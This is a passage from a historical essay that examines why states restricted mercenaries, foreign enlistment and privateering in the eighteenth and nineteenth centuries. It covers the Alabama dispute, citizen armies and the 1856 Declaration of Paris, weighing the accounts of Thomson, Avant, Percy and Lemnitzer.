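Althorp had a point, because a ban can also favour one side. Sir James Mackintosh, who led the opposition in 1819, complained that the bill favoured Spain, and it did threaten to cut off volunteers who were going mainly to the rebels. If neutrality required equal effects on both sides, neither banning volunteers nor allowing them would reliably achieve it. But a ban is easier to defend to a foreign government. Sir William Scott, an admiralty judge, defined strict neutrality as complete abstinence from helping either side, and a government that enforces this can at least say that none of its people are fighting.

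Britain hardly enforced the 1819 act. Volunteers kept leaving for South America, and the University of Oxford's *Foreign Enlistment* calls the Foreign Enlistment Acts largely a dead letter, with few prosecutions. It describes the 1819 act as mostly a gesture to Spain, since Britain was also promoting the independence of Spain's colonies. This is good evidence that foreign pressure produced the law, but much weaker evidence that the government wanted to control its subjects.

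### The *Alabama*

Forty years later, British neutrality failed at much greater cost, this time because of shipbuilders rather than volunteers. When the American Civil War began in 1861, Britain declared itself neutral between the Union and the Confederacy. Lemnitzer (2014) observes in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War* that neutrality law was the first area in which European states had to define their position towards the two sides.

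The Confederacy had no shipyards that could build cruisers, so it ordered them in Liverpool. In March 1862 the *Florida* left port disguised as a merchant ship. The Confederates refitted and commissioned her in the Bahamas, and she then raided Union shipping. The *Alabama* escaped in much the same way and became the most famous of these cruisers. British government lawyers had watched both ships but thought the evidence of Confederate ownership too weak to detain them.

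The *Alabama* was a cruiser of the Confederate navy, not a privateer, though the Confederacy also licensed some privateers. The private parties in the dispute were the British shipbuilders, who had used no force. The Union still accused Britain of breaching its neutrality, because a private sale on British territory had supplied the Confederacy with a warship.

In 1863 the British government tried to prevent a repetition by seizing another Liverpool ship, the *Alexandra*, before she could sail. The court ruled that building a ship was not in itself an offence and that nobody had proved she was meant for war. The government appealed, lost and had to release her. During the case, some Liverpool shipowners asked for stricter rules that would let officials act on suspicion, because they feared that cases like this would damage their reputation and ruin their business. Here some of the people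 whom the law would restrict wanted more control, although Thomson argues that the pressure for it came from other rulers and not from society.

In 1867 a commission of lawyers recommended much the same change. Parliament acted only after the Franco-Prussian War broke out in July 1870, passing a new Foreign Enlistment Act within weeks. The act made it an offence to build a ship intended for the military use of a foreign state at war with a country friendly to Britain. It also allowed officials to detain ships on suspicion and barred British subjects from joining the forces of such a state.

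The attorney general, Sir Robert Collier, said the purpose was to enforce neutrality at home, not to satisfy foreign powers. He also said it was to prevent another *Alabama*. That aim is hard to separate from satisfying foreign powers, since the *Alabama* mattered to Britain mainly because the United States was demanding compensation for the damage she had done.

Britain and the United States agreed in 1871 to submit the claims to arbitration. In 1872 the arbitrators, meeting in Geneva, ordered Britain to pay about $15 million. During the argument over the *Alabama*, *English Neutrality* reprinted Jefferson's offer to compensate Britain in the crisis of 1793. The offer showed that the United States had once accepted the kind of liability it now wanted Britain to accept.

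The *Alabama* is the clearest case of a neutral government paying heavily for private conduct and tightening its law. The award cannot have caused the 1870 act, because it came two years later, but the claims were already a serious dispute when the act passed. Arielli and colleagues find that British officials intervened more quickly in later wars and avoided major incidents, although shipbuilders complained that they were losing business. Even so, the dispute ended with a payment and not a war. The Union had threatened war over Britain's diplomatic relations with the Confederacy, which the British government decided, not private citizens.

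### Did wars prompt the laws?

Other countries adopted similar controls. At most three states had permanent restrictions on foreign military service in 1800. By 1938 nearly seven in ten did, and Thomson lists forty-nine that had passed such a restriction since 1794. Some of these were not independent decisions, because the 1870 act required colonial governors to proclaim it throughout the British Empire.

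Thomson reasons that if states passed these laws to protect their neutrality, they should have done so when a war made neutrality an issue. She tests this on twenty Latin American states by comparing the date of each law with a list of wars in the Americas.

| When the law was passed | Number of states | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| During a listed war | 2 | Ecuador and Honduras, both in 1906 |
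| Within a year or two of one | 3 | Bolivia, Mexico and the Dominican Republic |
| At another time | 15 | The rest |

Five of the states still had no such law when the First World War began, and none of them passed one during the war. Thomson concludes that the timing was completely random and that neutrality does not explain why the laws spread.

However, her list of wars is too short to support this. Apart from the two world wars, it includes only wars in the Americas, and it omits civil wars. Yet Britain passed its 1819 act in response to a colonial revolt, and the *Alabama* dispute arose from a civil war. Roscini notes in *Intervention in XIXth century international law* that revolutions and civil wars were frequent in Latin America, so its governments often had to decide how to treat a neighbour's rebels.

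Because of the omission, Thomson counts Colombia and Cuba as legislating in peacetime, although both passed their laws in 1936, the year the Spanish Civil War began. The timing may be a coincidence, but *Mercenaries and Adventurers* (2014) shows that Canada passed its act in response to that war, so a distant civil war could prompt a law. Thomson's longer list also includes a second Chilean law, passed in 1934 when neighbouring Bolivia was at war with Paraguay, but the test counts only Chile's first, from 1874.

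Adding more wars would not fix the test, though. If civil wars were almost constant, nearly any law would fall close to one, and a match would mean little. Settling the question would take evidence of what legislators in each country were worried about, not just when they passed their laws, and Thomson acknowledges that a study of this kind cannot examine every case.

She also argues that a state concerned only about neutrality could have passed a temporary law for each war. But in 1793 war came while the United States Congress was away, and the government had to prosecute Henfield without a statute. A sensible government might therefore pass a permanent law in peacetime because it expected to be neutral in some future war.

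The content of the laws is more revealing than their dates. By Thomson's count, sixteen states banned recruiting, eight banned enlisting and thirteen banned both. The other twelve passed more general laws against acts that could lead another state to retaliate. She lists a general law for ten of the twenty Latin American states in her test. Provoking foreign retaliation, which these laws prohibited, is very close to a definition of entanglement.

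### Control over citizens

Thomson instead prefers the explanation that governments wanted more power over their own people and that neutrality gave them an occasion and a justification for taking it. A government that simply forbade its citizens to fight abroad could expect resistance. If foreign powers were threatening to hold the whole country responsible, it could present the same ban as necessary for peace.

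The American case fits this well. Jefferson told the French that granting commissions in the United States infringed American sovereignty, especially when the commissions went to American citizens and led them to neglect "the duties they owe their own country". He was defending his government's authority over Americans as well as its neutrality. Congress also banned private military expeditions, including those that served no foreign state.

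Several European laws also support the explanation. Under France's code of 1804, Frenchmen who joined a foreign army could lose their status as Frenchmen. Italy and the Netherlands later adopted similar penalties, and Russia, Switzerland and Portugal took away political rights. These penalties applied to citizens wherever they went, so they did more than keep foreign recruiters off a country's territory. Thomson reads the British act of 1819 the same way, because it banned natural-born subjects from joining any foreign army, even one at peace. But the Spanish pressure and the weak enforcement of the act suggest that control was not its main purpose.

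The explanation is least convincing for Latin America. Thomson argues that the new states were weak, like the United States in 1793, and wanted to stop their citizens from plotting with foreign governments or raising private armies. If so, they should have acted soon after independence. The dates in her table show that fifteen of the twenty waited at least fifty years after becoming states to act, and Argentina waited more than a century.

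Many governments also left their citizens considerable freedom to fight in foreign wars. Where a state banned only recruiting, its citizens could generally still travel abroad and enlist. Liu and Kinsey, in *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm*, argue that limits on mercenaries were side effects of more basic norms, including neutrality and freedom of movement, and that policymakers largely did not care about mercenaries themselves. This would explain why governments stopped recruiters at home but let volunteers leave.

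Thomson's account is well supported for the United States, where foreign pressure and a weak government's need for authority appeared together. Her Latin American test does not show that the account holds in other countries. At most, the test casts doubt on the idea that each state legislated in response to a particular war. That doubt is not evidence that states wanted control over their citizens, because governments could also have copied one another's laws or legislated in advance of a war.

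Governments that restricted foreign service still sometimes let their citizens fight in foreign wars. Many of the laws allowed foreign service with the government's permission, and in 1835 Britain suspended its own act during a civil war in Spain. These governments claimed the right to decide when their citizens could fight for someone else, and that right became more valuable as they came to rely on those citizens for their own armies.

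## Nationalism and the claim on citizens' military service

In August 1793, a few weeks after a Philadelphia jury acquitted Gideon Henfield, France called on all its citizens to serve in the war and made unmarried men between eighteen and twenty-five liable for army service. By early 1795 French forces had conquered Belgium, the Dutch Republic and the left bank of the Rhine. Over the following century most European governments decided that their armies should consist of their own citizens.

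According to the nationalist explanation, hired soldiering ended because people came to think of an army as a nation defending itself. They therefore believed that foreigners should not serve in it and that citizens should not serve in another country's army. The explanation does not depend on conscription. In *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, the political scientist Avant (2000) counts any force of citizens fighting for their own country as a citizen army, including volunteers, because Britain and the United States never fully adopted conscription.

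### What nationalism predicts

The explanation combines three claims. Citizens fight better than hired foreigners because they care who wins. States wanted to keep their own manpower for their own armies. And fighting for a foreign paymaster came to seem wrong, even where it was useful. A government acting on only one of these ideas would ban different things, and so would a government worried about accountability:

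| Motive | Foreigners in the state's own army | Its citizens in foreign armies |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens fight better | Stop hiring them | No reason to object |
| The state wants its own manpower | Hire any who are useful | Forbid it, even in peacetime |
| Hired service is wrong | Stop hiring them, even in an emergency | Forbid it for pay, perhaps not for a cause |
| Accountability | No reason to object | Forbid it where it could provoke another state |

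A government that hires foreigners while forbidding its own people to enlist abroad could be short of men or afraid of complaints from other governments. Peacetime bans help to distinguish these motives, because a citizen who joins a foreign army at peace is still lost to his own country's forces but is unlikely to cause a dispute.

### Did citizens fight better?

Barry Posen's *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power* (1993) gives a military version of the argument. The French armies of the 1790s could replace heavy losses, and their soldiers could fight in loose formations, away from their officers, because they had reasons of their own not to run away. Rival states had to copy France or risk defeat. Governments then used schools to spread national feeling, since literate and committed men made better soldiers. Like Thomson, Posen thinks the pressure came from other states, but he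 attributes it to their armies rather than their diplomatic protests.

Avant doubts that the French victories proved the value of citizen soldiers. At Auerstedt in 1806, one of two defeats that nearly destroyed Prussia, about 48,000 Prussians lost to 26,000 French. The Prussian commander was overcautious, princes insisted on commanding their own troops separately, and the king thought spying was beneath him. Conservative officers proposed a smaller, better-trained army, which would have been a reasonable remedy if combined with better generals. It could also have kept its foreign soldiers. Prussian captains had tended to keep foreigners on duty while sending native conscripts home on leave, and Britain fought the French successfully in Spain with many German troops.

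Avant gives a political explanation for Prussia's choice. The defeats discredited the king's conservative advisers, and he appointed reformers to the commission that investigated the losses. The reformers already had plans for a citizen army and argued that France had won because it had one. In 1813 Prussia stopped recruiting foreigners, made military service a universal obligation and helped to defeat Napoleon. Its new militia was poorly trained and its regular army was not much larger than in 1806, so citizen soldiers may not have decided the outcome. But reformers in other countries took Prussia as their model.

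Avant compares six periods in France, Prussia and Britain, and finds major reform only where a military failure coincided with divisions among the ruling elite. Britain changed little after losing the American War of Independence, because Parliament and the officers both wanted to keep selling commissions to gentlemen and neither wanted a mass army. Britain's reform in the 1870s is the least convincing case, because one of the two failures Avant cites is the Crimean War, in which the army performed badly but Britain was on the winning side.

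Avant also uses Prussia to argue against Thomson. Neutrality explains American policy in the 1790s well, but Prussia became the model for modern armies, and it gave up foreign soldiers because its leaders believed that citizens fought better. If laws against foreign enlistment had cut off the supply of recruits, governments should have tried to hire foreigners and failed, but Avant finds little evidence of this. Thomson's tables support Avant on Prussia. They list no permanent Prussian law against foreign service, and a German one only in 1871, nearly sixty years after Prussia stopped hiring foreigners.

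Recruiting soldiers abroad did cause trouble at least once, however. When British agents looked for recruits in the United States during the Crimean War, the American government considered this a breach of its neutrality and expelled the British minister in 1856.

The evidence on army size is a problem for Posen's argument. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilized. Armies grew much larger once railways could move and supply them. National feeling may still have made soldiers more willing to fight. Railways also cannot explain why Prussia stopped using foreign soldiers, because it did so before the railways came.

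### Keeping citizens at home

Needing more men does not by itself lead a state to reject foreigners. Wilson's *Foreign Military Labour in Early Modern Europe* (2024) reports that European armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1800, more than three times the growth of the population, and that no government managed to fill its forces entirely from its own inhabitants. Rulers met the need partly by recruiting abroad.

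The need for soldiers is a better reason to stop citizens from leaving. Thomson accepts this part of the nationalist explanation, arguing that governments building national armies claimed a monopoly on their citizens' military service. Some of the laws she lists, such as France's code of 1804, took away the nationality of men who served abroad. France repeated the penalty in a 1927 statute, and Italy, the Netherlands, Costa Rica (1889) and Iraq (1924) adopted similar measures. Thomson also lists Belgium in 1807, but Belgium was then part of France, so this was hardly a separate decision.

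These laws are better evidence that governments connected citizenship with military loyalty than that they were short of recruits. The threat of losing their nationality may have deterred some men from leaving, which fits the manpower claim, but a government that carried out the threat lost the man for good, while prison or a fine would have left him available to serve. Taking away his nationality makes more sense if the government wanted to be able to tell foreign powers that he was no longer its responsibility, or if it believed that a man who fought for another country had given up his place in his own.

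British law counts against the manpower claim more directly. The 1819 ban applied even in peacetime. The 1870 act covered all British subjects, but only if they joined a state at war with a country friendly to Britain. Avant calls the 1870 act a blanket restriction, which is true of the people it covered but not of the armies they could join. Parliament passed it while Edward Cardwell, the war secretary, was reorganising the army to attract more British recruits. A government that wanted to keep its men for its own army would have had strong reason to keep the peacetime ban, but Britain dropped it. The new law closely matches what the accountability explanation predicts.

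### Did hired service come to seem wrong?

The political scientist Percy (2007) argues in *Mercenaries* that moral disapproval restrained states from using hired soldiers. Under this norm, mercenaries are immoral because they use force outside legitimate control and because they fight for money instead of a larger cause. Percy traces the norm from medieval Europe to the private security companies of the Iraq war. She argues that it helped drive independent mercenary bands out of medieval Europe, and that nobody can explain the later change to citizen armies without it.

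Thomson argues that the norm against mercenaries grew out of the laws rulers adopted to control their own people, rather than causing those laws. In her account, most rulers benefited from mercenaries and did not set out to get rid of them. Percy argues that the disapproval of mercenaries is centuries older than those laws.

An old and powerful norm against mercenaries is hard to reconcile with Wilson's finding that foreigners were a major element in virtually all European armies from the early sixteenth century to the mid-nineteenth. Percy's division of the norm into objections about control and about causes suggests an answer. Kings could remove the objection about control by putting foreign regiments under their own officers, as they did from the fifteenth century. The objection about causes remained, and it became more serious once people expected soldiers to fight for a nation. Nationalism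 would then explain why an old dislike of mercenaries began to affect regular armies, which agrees with Wilson's view that foreign soldiers lost their legitimacy as the ideal of the citizen in arms developed.

Loyalty limited whom soldiers would serve even before nationalism narrowed the choice further. Roger Williams, a Welsh soldier who had run out of money, joined the Spanish army in 1574. In the account that *From Byron to bin Laden* quotes, he explained that to his knowledge there was then "no dispute betwixt Her Majesty" and the Spanish king. He was willing to serve a foreign ruler but cared whether that ruler was his queen's enemy. Thomson writes that the identity of buyers and sellers in the market for soldiers "meant almost nothing", but Wilson finds that there was no free market for force, because religion, dynastic ties and geography limited where men would serve and whom rulers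 would hire.

Percy's argument is also hard to test against modern law. In an article published the same year as the book, Percy says that the strong norm made the international law on mercenaries weak, because states wrote a definition around exactly what they objected to. If weak laws count as evidence of a strong norm, the laws can hardly disprove it. A better test is what governments do when they badly need soldiers.

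### Britain hires foreigners in 1854

In December 1854 the British army in the Crimea was short of men, so the government asked Parliament for permission to enlist foreigners. Britain then hired about 16,500 Germans, Swiss and Italians, but the war with Russia ended before any of them fought. Thomson calls this the last time a state raised an army of foreigners.

Supporters of the bill relied on precedent. According to Hansard, one speaker on 19 December recalled that only two members had opposed an act of 1804 admitting German troops. Ten years before that act, Charles James Fox had complained about foreign troops in Britain only because Parliament had not consented to them. According to Avant, supporters also argued that recruiting so many men at home would upset the labour market and send new recruits into battle too soon.

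The bill met much more opposition in 1854 than the act of 1804 had. Conservatives said that hiring foreigners would make Britain look desperate and demoralize British troops, and that other countries would send only their worst men. They also expected recruiting in Europe to annoy other governments. One critic asked how Britain could object if Russia hired privateers from the United States, once Parliament had accepted that a neutral country could hire out its men.

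These objections were mostly practical. In the Hansard record of the 22 December debate, an opponent who spoke of "foreign mercenaries" added that he had no wish to disparage German soldiers, and asked how much time Britain would save by hiring them. Liu and Kinsey, who studied documents from the Napoleonic Wars, the Crimean War and the wars of decolonization, find that policymakers were broadly indifferent to mercenaries and that governments often set aside the norm against hiring them when their interests required it. The strength of the opposition suggests that "indifferent" is too strong a word for Parliament in 1854, though it still passed the government's bill. Belief in citizen soldiers had made hiring foreigners embarrassing but not impossible, and the wish to spare British workers was a reason to hire them.

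### The Foreign Legion and the Gurkhas

France founded its Foreign Legion in 1831, less than forty years after calling its own citizens to arms. The Legion reached 45,000 men in 1940, and in the 1980s it had about 8,300, from more than a hundred countries. Its soldiers can apply for French citizenship after five years. France therefore threatened to take nationality away from Frenchmen who fought for others while offering it to foreigners who fought for France. A state that wants manpower would do this, but the policy also preserves the connection between citizenship and military service, because foreigners can earn citizenship by serving.

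The Gurkhas are soldiers from Nepal whom the English East India Company began to recruit in 1815. When India became independent in 1947, Britain and India divided the Gurkha regiments between them by agreement with Nepal. Nepal insisted that the two armies pay Gurkhas the same and never make them fight other Gurkhas, Hindus or civilians. By 1980 between 6,000 and 8,500 served Britain and at least 75,000 served India.

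Both forces are permanent units of regular armies, so the objection that mercenaries act outside legitimate control largely does not apply to them. They are harder to reconcile with the belief that citizens fight better, since the governments that employ them have kept them for generations. The Gurkhas also do not fit the accountability argument well, because Nepal openly lets its citizens fight in other countries' wars.

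Thomson regards such units as exceptions, mainly left over from empires, and notes that governments now disguise what they once did openly. During the Vietnam War the United States paid South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand for the use of their troops. The Thai press called the arrangement mercenary. An American general considered hiring Gurkhas in 1966, and the army's historians list American dislike of mercenaries as one of the obstacles. This is some of the best evidence for Percy's norm, because how the arrangement would look mattered more than the money.

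But foreign recruits are too common to be only a leftover from empire. Thomson counted eighteen states with foreigners in their standing armies in the 1980s. Grasmeder, in War on the Rocks, puts the number today at more than thirty and says the practice has grown since the Cold War. The academic version of this research, *Leaning on Legionnaires* (Grasmeder 2021), finds that states recruit foreigners when they face a serious threat to their territory, when politics makes it hard to recruit more citizens, or both. In 1854, politics made it hard for Britain to recruit more citizens, but its territory was not under serious threat.

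*Foreign legionnaires and military mutinies* (2025), which covers 1948 to 2015, finds that the risk of mutiny is higher when a state begins to recruit foreigners. Once the policy is established, however, foreign recruits can reduce the risk that other grievances lead to mutiny. A government can therefore have good military reasons to hesitate before hiring foreigners and to keep those it already has.

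### Privateers and company armies

Nationalism explains much less about the other kinds of licensed violence. Privateers were often patriotic citizens attacking their own country's enemies. If citizens make the best fighters, national feeling was a reason to commission more privateers. The manpower claim partly applies, because privateers competed with navies for sailors. But a government could deal with this without giving up privateering, as Massachusetts did in 1777 by limiting where privateers could recruit.

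The company armies fit this explanation even less well. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian, and the British crown kept a large Indian army after taking over the company's powers in 1858. Avant observes that British politicians worried less about using foreign soldiers in India than in Europe. Fotherby (2009), in *Foreign Princes in Far Off Lands*, argues that even if a norm against mercenaries existed by the early twentieth century, it did little to stop European powers from hiring soldiers for colonial purposes. A belief that nations should fight their own wars cannot explain why governments took over armies of colonial subjects and kept them.

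Avant suggests that if citizens share in their country's sovereignty, foreign governments have more reason to see their actions as its policy, and rulers find it harder to call their violence abroad a private matter. Nationalism would then have strengthened accountability instead of competing with it. A privateer's patriotism would make his government's denials of responsibility less believable, even though it gave the government no reason to prefer a professional sailor.

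The argument is plausible, but it predicts a different rule from the one most governments adopted. If a citizen represents his nation, his state should answer for him wherever he goes, much as the Mughal emperor held the English responsible for pirates based in Madagascar. The laws that took away nationality did apply to citizens abroad. But the American act of 1794 let citizens leave and enlist elsewhere, and it restricted foreigners on American soil as well as Americans. In the *Alabama* dispute, Britain had to pay because the ship came from a British port, whatever the crew's nationality.

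## The ban on privateering in 1856 and the rise of professional navies

On 16 April 1856, after negotiating an end to the Crimean War in Paris, Britain, France, Russia, Turkey, Sardinia, Austria and Prussia signed a short declaration on war at sea. Its first rule abolished privateering. Neither Britain nor France had commissioned a privateer for more than forty years. Some historians conclude that the governments were giving up a weapon that navies had already replaced. Others think that Britain, which had the strongest navy, was taking a dangerous weapon away from weaker countries.

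### What the four rules changed

Warring states had long disagreed about what they could take from neutral merchants. Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024), in *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*, explain that Britain went by who owned the goods and France by who owned the ship. A British captain could take French sugar out of a Dutch ship but had to spare Dutch goods on a French one. French captains followed the opposite rule, sparing enemy goods on neutral ships but taking neutral goods from enemy ships. Britain and France needed a common practice when they became allies against Russia in 1854, and Britain agreed to leave enemy goods on neutral ships alone during the war. The Declaration of Paris made protection for neutral trade permanent and added the ban on privateers.

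| Rule | Practice before the Crimean War | Who gave something up |
|---|---|---|
| Privateering is abolished | Any state at war could commission privateers | States that might need them |
| Enemy goods are safe on a neutral ship, except contraband | Most states accepted this, but Britain did not | Britain |
| Neutral goods are safe on an enemy ship, except contraband | Britain accepted this, but France traditionally did not | France |
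| A blockade is binding only if there are enough ships to enforce it | States already accepted this in principle | Nobody, in principle |

Thomson cites legal writers who regarded the last two rules as settled law before 1856, but that view overlooks French practice on neutral goods carried on enemy ships.

Britain made the largest concession on neutral trade. A country at war with Britain could now ship its goods in neutral vessels, where the Royal Navy could not seize them. A critic in the House of Lords complained that the government was throwing away a right that Pitt and Canning had considered the mainstay of British naval power. But Britain gave up less than he feared, because it could still seize contraband, goods that help an enemy fight, and governments had not agreed on what counted. During the First World War Britain kept adding to its contraband list until it covered almost everything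 except ostrich feathers, according to a description that Yeneroğlu and Budak quote.

Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, told Queen Victoria that Britain would gain from the ban because it had the world's most extensive sea trade for privateers to attack and the largest navy, "which can do that which Privateers would perform". He added that in the last war with France, privateers fitted out in foreign ports had done British trade a great deal of damage, even though Britain had kept the French fleet confined to port.

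The ban also left the Royal Navy free to capture enemy merchant ships and the enemy cargo they carried. An enemy that had signed the declaration and had no strong navy could no longer respond by licensing its own merchants to raid British shipping.

### Why the rules were indivisible

Count Walewski, the French foreign minister, proposed the declaration to the congress, though Thomson finds it unclear exactly why. The historian Jan Lemnitzer's article *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) traces the idea to London, using government records from Britain, France, Austria, Germany and the United States. British officials had been discussing a ban since 1853. They considered making the wartime concession to neutrals permanent if the United States would give up privateering, and they told the French government. France then turned this exchange into a proposal for the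 whole congress, which Lemnitzer calls a package deal.

At Walewski's suggestion, the signatories agreed that a state had to accept all four rules or none, and that no signatory could make a new agreement on neutral trade that left one out. Britain needed this condition because many states wanted protection for their trade in wartime, but few had Britain's reasons to care about privateers. If states could have accepted the rules separately, they could have taken the British concession without giving up privateering in return.

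The condition also blocked an American campaign. By 1854 the United States had treaties with some twenty countries that protected enemy goods on neutral ships but did not ban privateering. It then asked all the maritime powers to accept the same principle. Russia signed an agreement on neutral trade that year, and the Two Sicilies and Peru followed, according to the documents collected in Piggott's *The Declaration of Paris 1856* (1919). But most governments consulted Britain, which advised them to insist on a ban on privateering, and Prussia told the Americans that it would. After April 1856 the signatories could no longer make the kind of treaty the United States wanted, although their older treaties remained in force.

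Lemnitzer argues that the plan was to isolate the United States and then force it to accept the ban. Thomson quotes a British minister who expected this isolation, writing that if the Americans held out over privateering, "the whole civilized world will be against them".

By March 1858, the signatories had invited forty-six states to join, and forty-two had done so. That number overstates the breadth of support for the ban. Twenty-seven of the forty-two entries in Thomson's list are German or Italian, and many of those states, including Bavaria and Saxony, had no coast and so lost nothing by promising not to send out privateers.

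Thomson also says that Russia had no objection to the ban because it was not traditionally a privateering state. But in 1854 the tsar had asked the United States to let him commission American citizens as privateers against Britain and France, so Russia did give something up by accepting the ban. It had just lost a war, however, and in exchange it gained protections for neutral trade that it had first demanded in 1780.

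### Two naval explanations

Naval professionalization means the growth of permanent state navies with specialized warships, career officers and central command. It could have ended privateering in two different ways.

According to the obsolescence explanation, professional navies made privateers useless. Yeneroğlu and Budak make this case for the major powers. After its victory at Trafalgar in 1805, Britain found that blockading enemy ports worked better than licensing raiders, and industrial growth later gave governments enough revenue to keep large navies in peacetime. If this is the whole explanation, both strong and weak naval powers should have lost interest in privateers. No state should have had to concede much to get a ban, and any privateers still at sea should have failed because warships outclassed them.

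According to the disarmament explanation, Britain, the strongest naval power, banned privateers because they were still effective. If so, Britain should have been willing to make concessions to get the ban. The countries that refused it should have been those that might have to fight a stronger navy, and countries should have come to favour it once their own fleets were stronger.

The bargain supports the disarmament explanation, since Britain is unlikely to have given up a valuable right to get rid of a useless weapon. *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (Lemnitzer 2014) describes the declaration as an aggressive and successful British move against the main American weapon. Britain and the United States had the world's two largest merchant fleets, but the American navy was small and weak. In a review of the book, Hattendorf (2015) explains that the Americans could easily convert merchant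 ships into privateers, which made the merchant fleet their main strategic weapon.

British officials saw the danger the same way. J. D. Harding, who advised the queen on law, told her that abolition would be especially valuable "in case of a war with the United States". They could look back to the War of 1812, when American privateers took at least 1,200 British vessels and the American navy took about 250, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Yes, Privateers Mattered* (2014).

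It is still fair to call privateering obsolete in most other countries, where, as Hattendorf says, it was largely forgotten by the 1850s. Obsolescence is also half of Palmerston's argument, since Britain did not need privateers when its navy could do their work. But even with the strongest navy, Britain had not protected its merchants from French privateers, so privateering could still be useful to Britain's enemies.

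### The American refusal

In July 1856, William Marcy, the American secretary of state, replied to the declaration. *Sea History* (1991) records his argument that the United States, with a small navy and a large merchant marine, would be at a serious disadvantage against a great power if it gave up privateers. But he offered to accept the ban if the powers would also protect private property at sea from capture by warships. He answered the objection that privateers were greedy by saying that naval crews received prize money too.

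If Britain had mainly wanted to keep merchants safe, this offer, soon known as the Marcy amendment, would have served it better than the declaration did, because it protected them from navies as well as privateers. But the amendment would also have stopped the Royal Navy from capturing enemy merchant ships, and Britain wanted to end other countries' raids on trade while keeping the ability to carry out its own. Businessmen in the German port of Bremen campaigned for the amendment and, by Hattendorf's account, nearly isolated Britain, but the powers never adopted it.

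The American motive is harder to identify. Crawford emphasises that the United States had been asking for immunity for merchant ships since its foundation. Its negotiators proposed it to Britain at the end of the War of Independence, along with a promise that neither country would commission privateers against the other, but Britain did not accept. Prussia agreed to both points in a treaty of 1785, but no other country accepted immunity until Italy did in 1871. The idea came from a belief that merchants served all mankind and that free trade would make wars rarer. It also suited a country with many merchant ships and few warships, so the events of 1856 cannot show whether the government was acting on principle or out of interest.

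By the end of the century the United States had a strong navy, which would have profited from the right to capture enemy merchant ships. Yet it again proposed making merchant ships immune from capture at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, and Crawford finds that it abandoned the principle only on 7 December 1941, the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A government that thought only about relative naval strength would have dropped the proposal decades earlier. The disarmament explanation therefore accounts for British policy better than for American policy.

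### Spain and Mexico

Spain and Mexico accepted every rule except the ban on privateering. Wagner explains in an essay on the Spanish-American War that Spain was worried about its Caribbean colonies. Spain wanted to be able to reply in kind if the United States could send privateers against them. Mexico, which had lost a war to the United States in 1848, may have had a similar reason.

Neither the American nor the Spanish refusal makes sense if privateers were useless. Spain's reason also adds to the disarmament explanation, because Spain was responding to the American refusal as well as to its own weakness at sea. Giving up the right to use privateers was risky while a likely enemy kept it.

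The declaration bound its members only towards one another, so it did not remove that risk. When Spain and Chile went to war in 1865, Chile had accepted the declaration but Spain had not accepted the ban. Governments therefore agreed that Chile could lawfully commission privateers against Spain.

### The Confederate privateers

The first major war after the declaration was the American Civil War, and neither side had signed the declaration, as Lemnitzer notes in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War*. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, began accepting applications for letters of marque within days of the first fighting in April 1861. The disarmament explanation predicts this, since the Confederacy was a much weaker naval power than the Union.

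The Union's response fits even better. It now had the stronger navy, and it offered to join the declaration that its government had rejected five years earlier. The Union hoped that Britain and France would then have to treat Confederate privateers as pirates. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, doubted that the offer was sincere and found its timing "rather amusing". Britain and France had already recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent, a party with the rights of a state at war, and would not let the Union give up those rights on the Confederacy's behalf. When it became clear that they would not act against the privateers, the Union withdrew its offer.

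The Confederate privateers failed anyway. Wagner explains that the European powers, as neutrals, did not let either side sell captured ships in their ports. Privateers depended on those sales for income. Without foreign ports, Confederate captains had to bring each prize home past the Union blockade. They therefore stayed close to the Southern coast, and by 1862 they had largely disappeared.

The blockade supports the obsolescence explanation, because a professional navy carried it out. But Confederate naval cruisers such as the *Alabama* still raided merchant ships around the world after the privateers had gone. They could do so because their government paid for them and they did not have to sell what they captured. Privateers failed because they could no longer make a living, and closed ports contributed to this at least as much as Union warships did.

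### Private ships under naval command

Governments could still use private ships if the navy commanded them. In 1870 Prussia, at war with France, announced it would raise a "volunteer navy". France asked Britain whether this was privateering under another name. The British government's lawyers thought the two differed substantially, but nobody had to settle the question because Prussia never formed the fleet.

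Neither the United States nor Spain had accepted the ban, so both could lawfully have used privateers in their war of 1898, but neither did. Admiral Pascual Cervera, who commanded the main Spanish fleet, thought that the character of modern ships made privateering almost impossible. His view is a technical form of the obsolescence explanation, which Wagner tests against four fast passenger liners that the American navy took into service.

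The liners *St. Louis*, *St. Paul*, *Harvard* and *Yale* could make twenty-one knots, faster than nearly all the navy's large warships. They had naval captains but kept their ordinary civilian crews. They searched for Cervera's fleet, carried troops to Cuba and captured Spanish merchant ships, for which the crews received prize money. The *St. Louis* also cut undersea telegraph cables. Volunteers with little experience at sea filled gaps in the crews of other auxiliary ships. Some officers complained about these volunteers, but others found them fairly efficient after a few weeks.

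Wagner concludes that privateering was still technically feasible. The evidence shows that civilians could operate modern ships in a war, but not that investors could have profited from privateers, because the liners worked for the navy and did not depend on selling prizes. The liners also show how little had to change when privateering ended. The ships still belonged to private owners and the crews still shared in the captures, but a naval officer now decided where the ship went and what it attacked. Congress did not abolish prize money in the navy until 1899.

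### Why Spain held back in 1898

The United States had the stronger fleet, so the disarmament explanation easily accounts for its decision not to use privateers. It also wanted to keep the European powers, whose merchants disliked privateering, out of the war.

Spain is a much harder case because it had the weaker navy, a legal right to use privateers, and plenty of American shipping to attack. One American war plan of 1896 assumed that Spain would use privateers. Spain reserved the right, but told its ambassadors to explain in confidence that it would not exercise it for the present unless the neutral powers failed to observe strict neutrality. In the meantime, it organised merchant ships as auxiliary cruisers under naval discipline.

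Wagner argues that Spain refrained from using privateers for diplomatic reasons. Its only realistic hope of victory was a European ally, so it presented itself as the law-abiding victim of American aggression, and using privateers would have ruined that effort. They remained useful as a threat, especially to Britain, which bought American wheat and cotton and sympathized with the United States.

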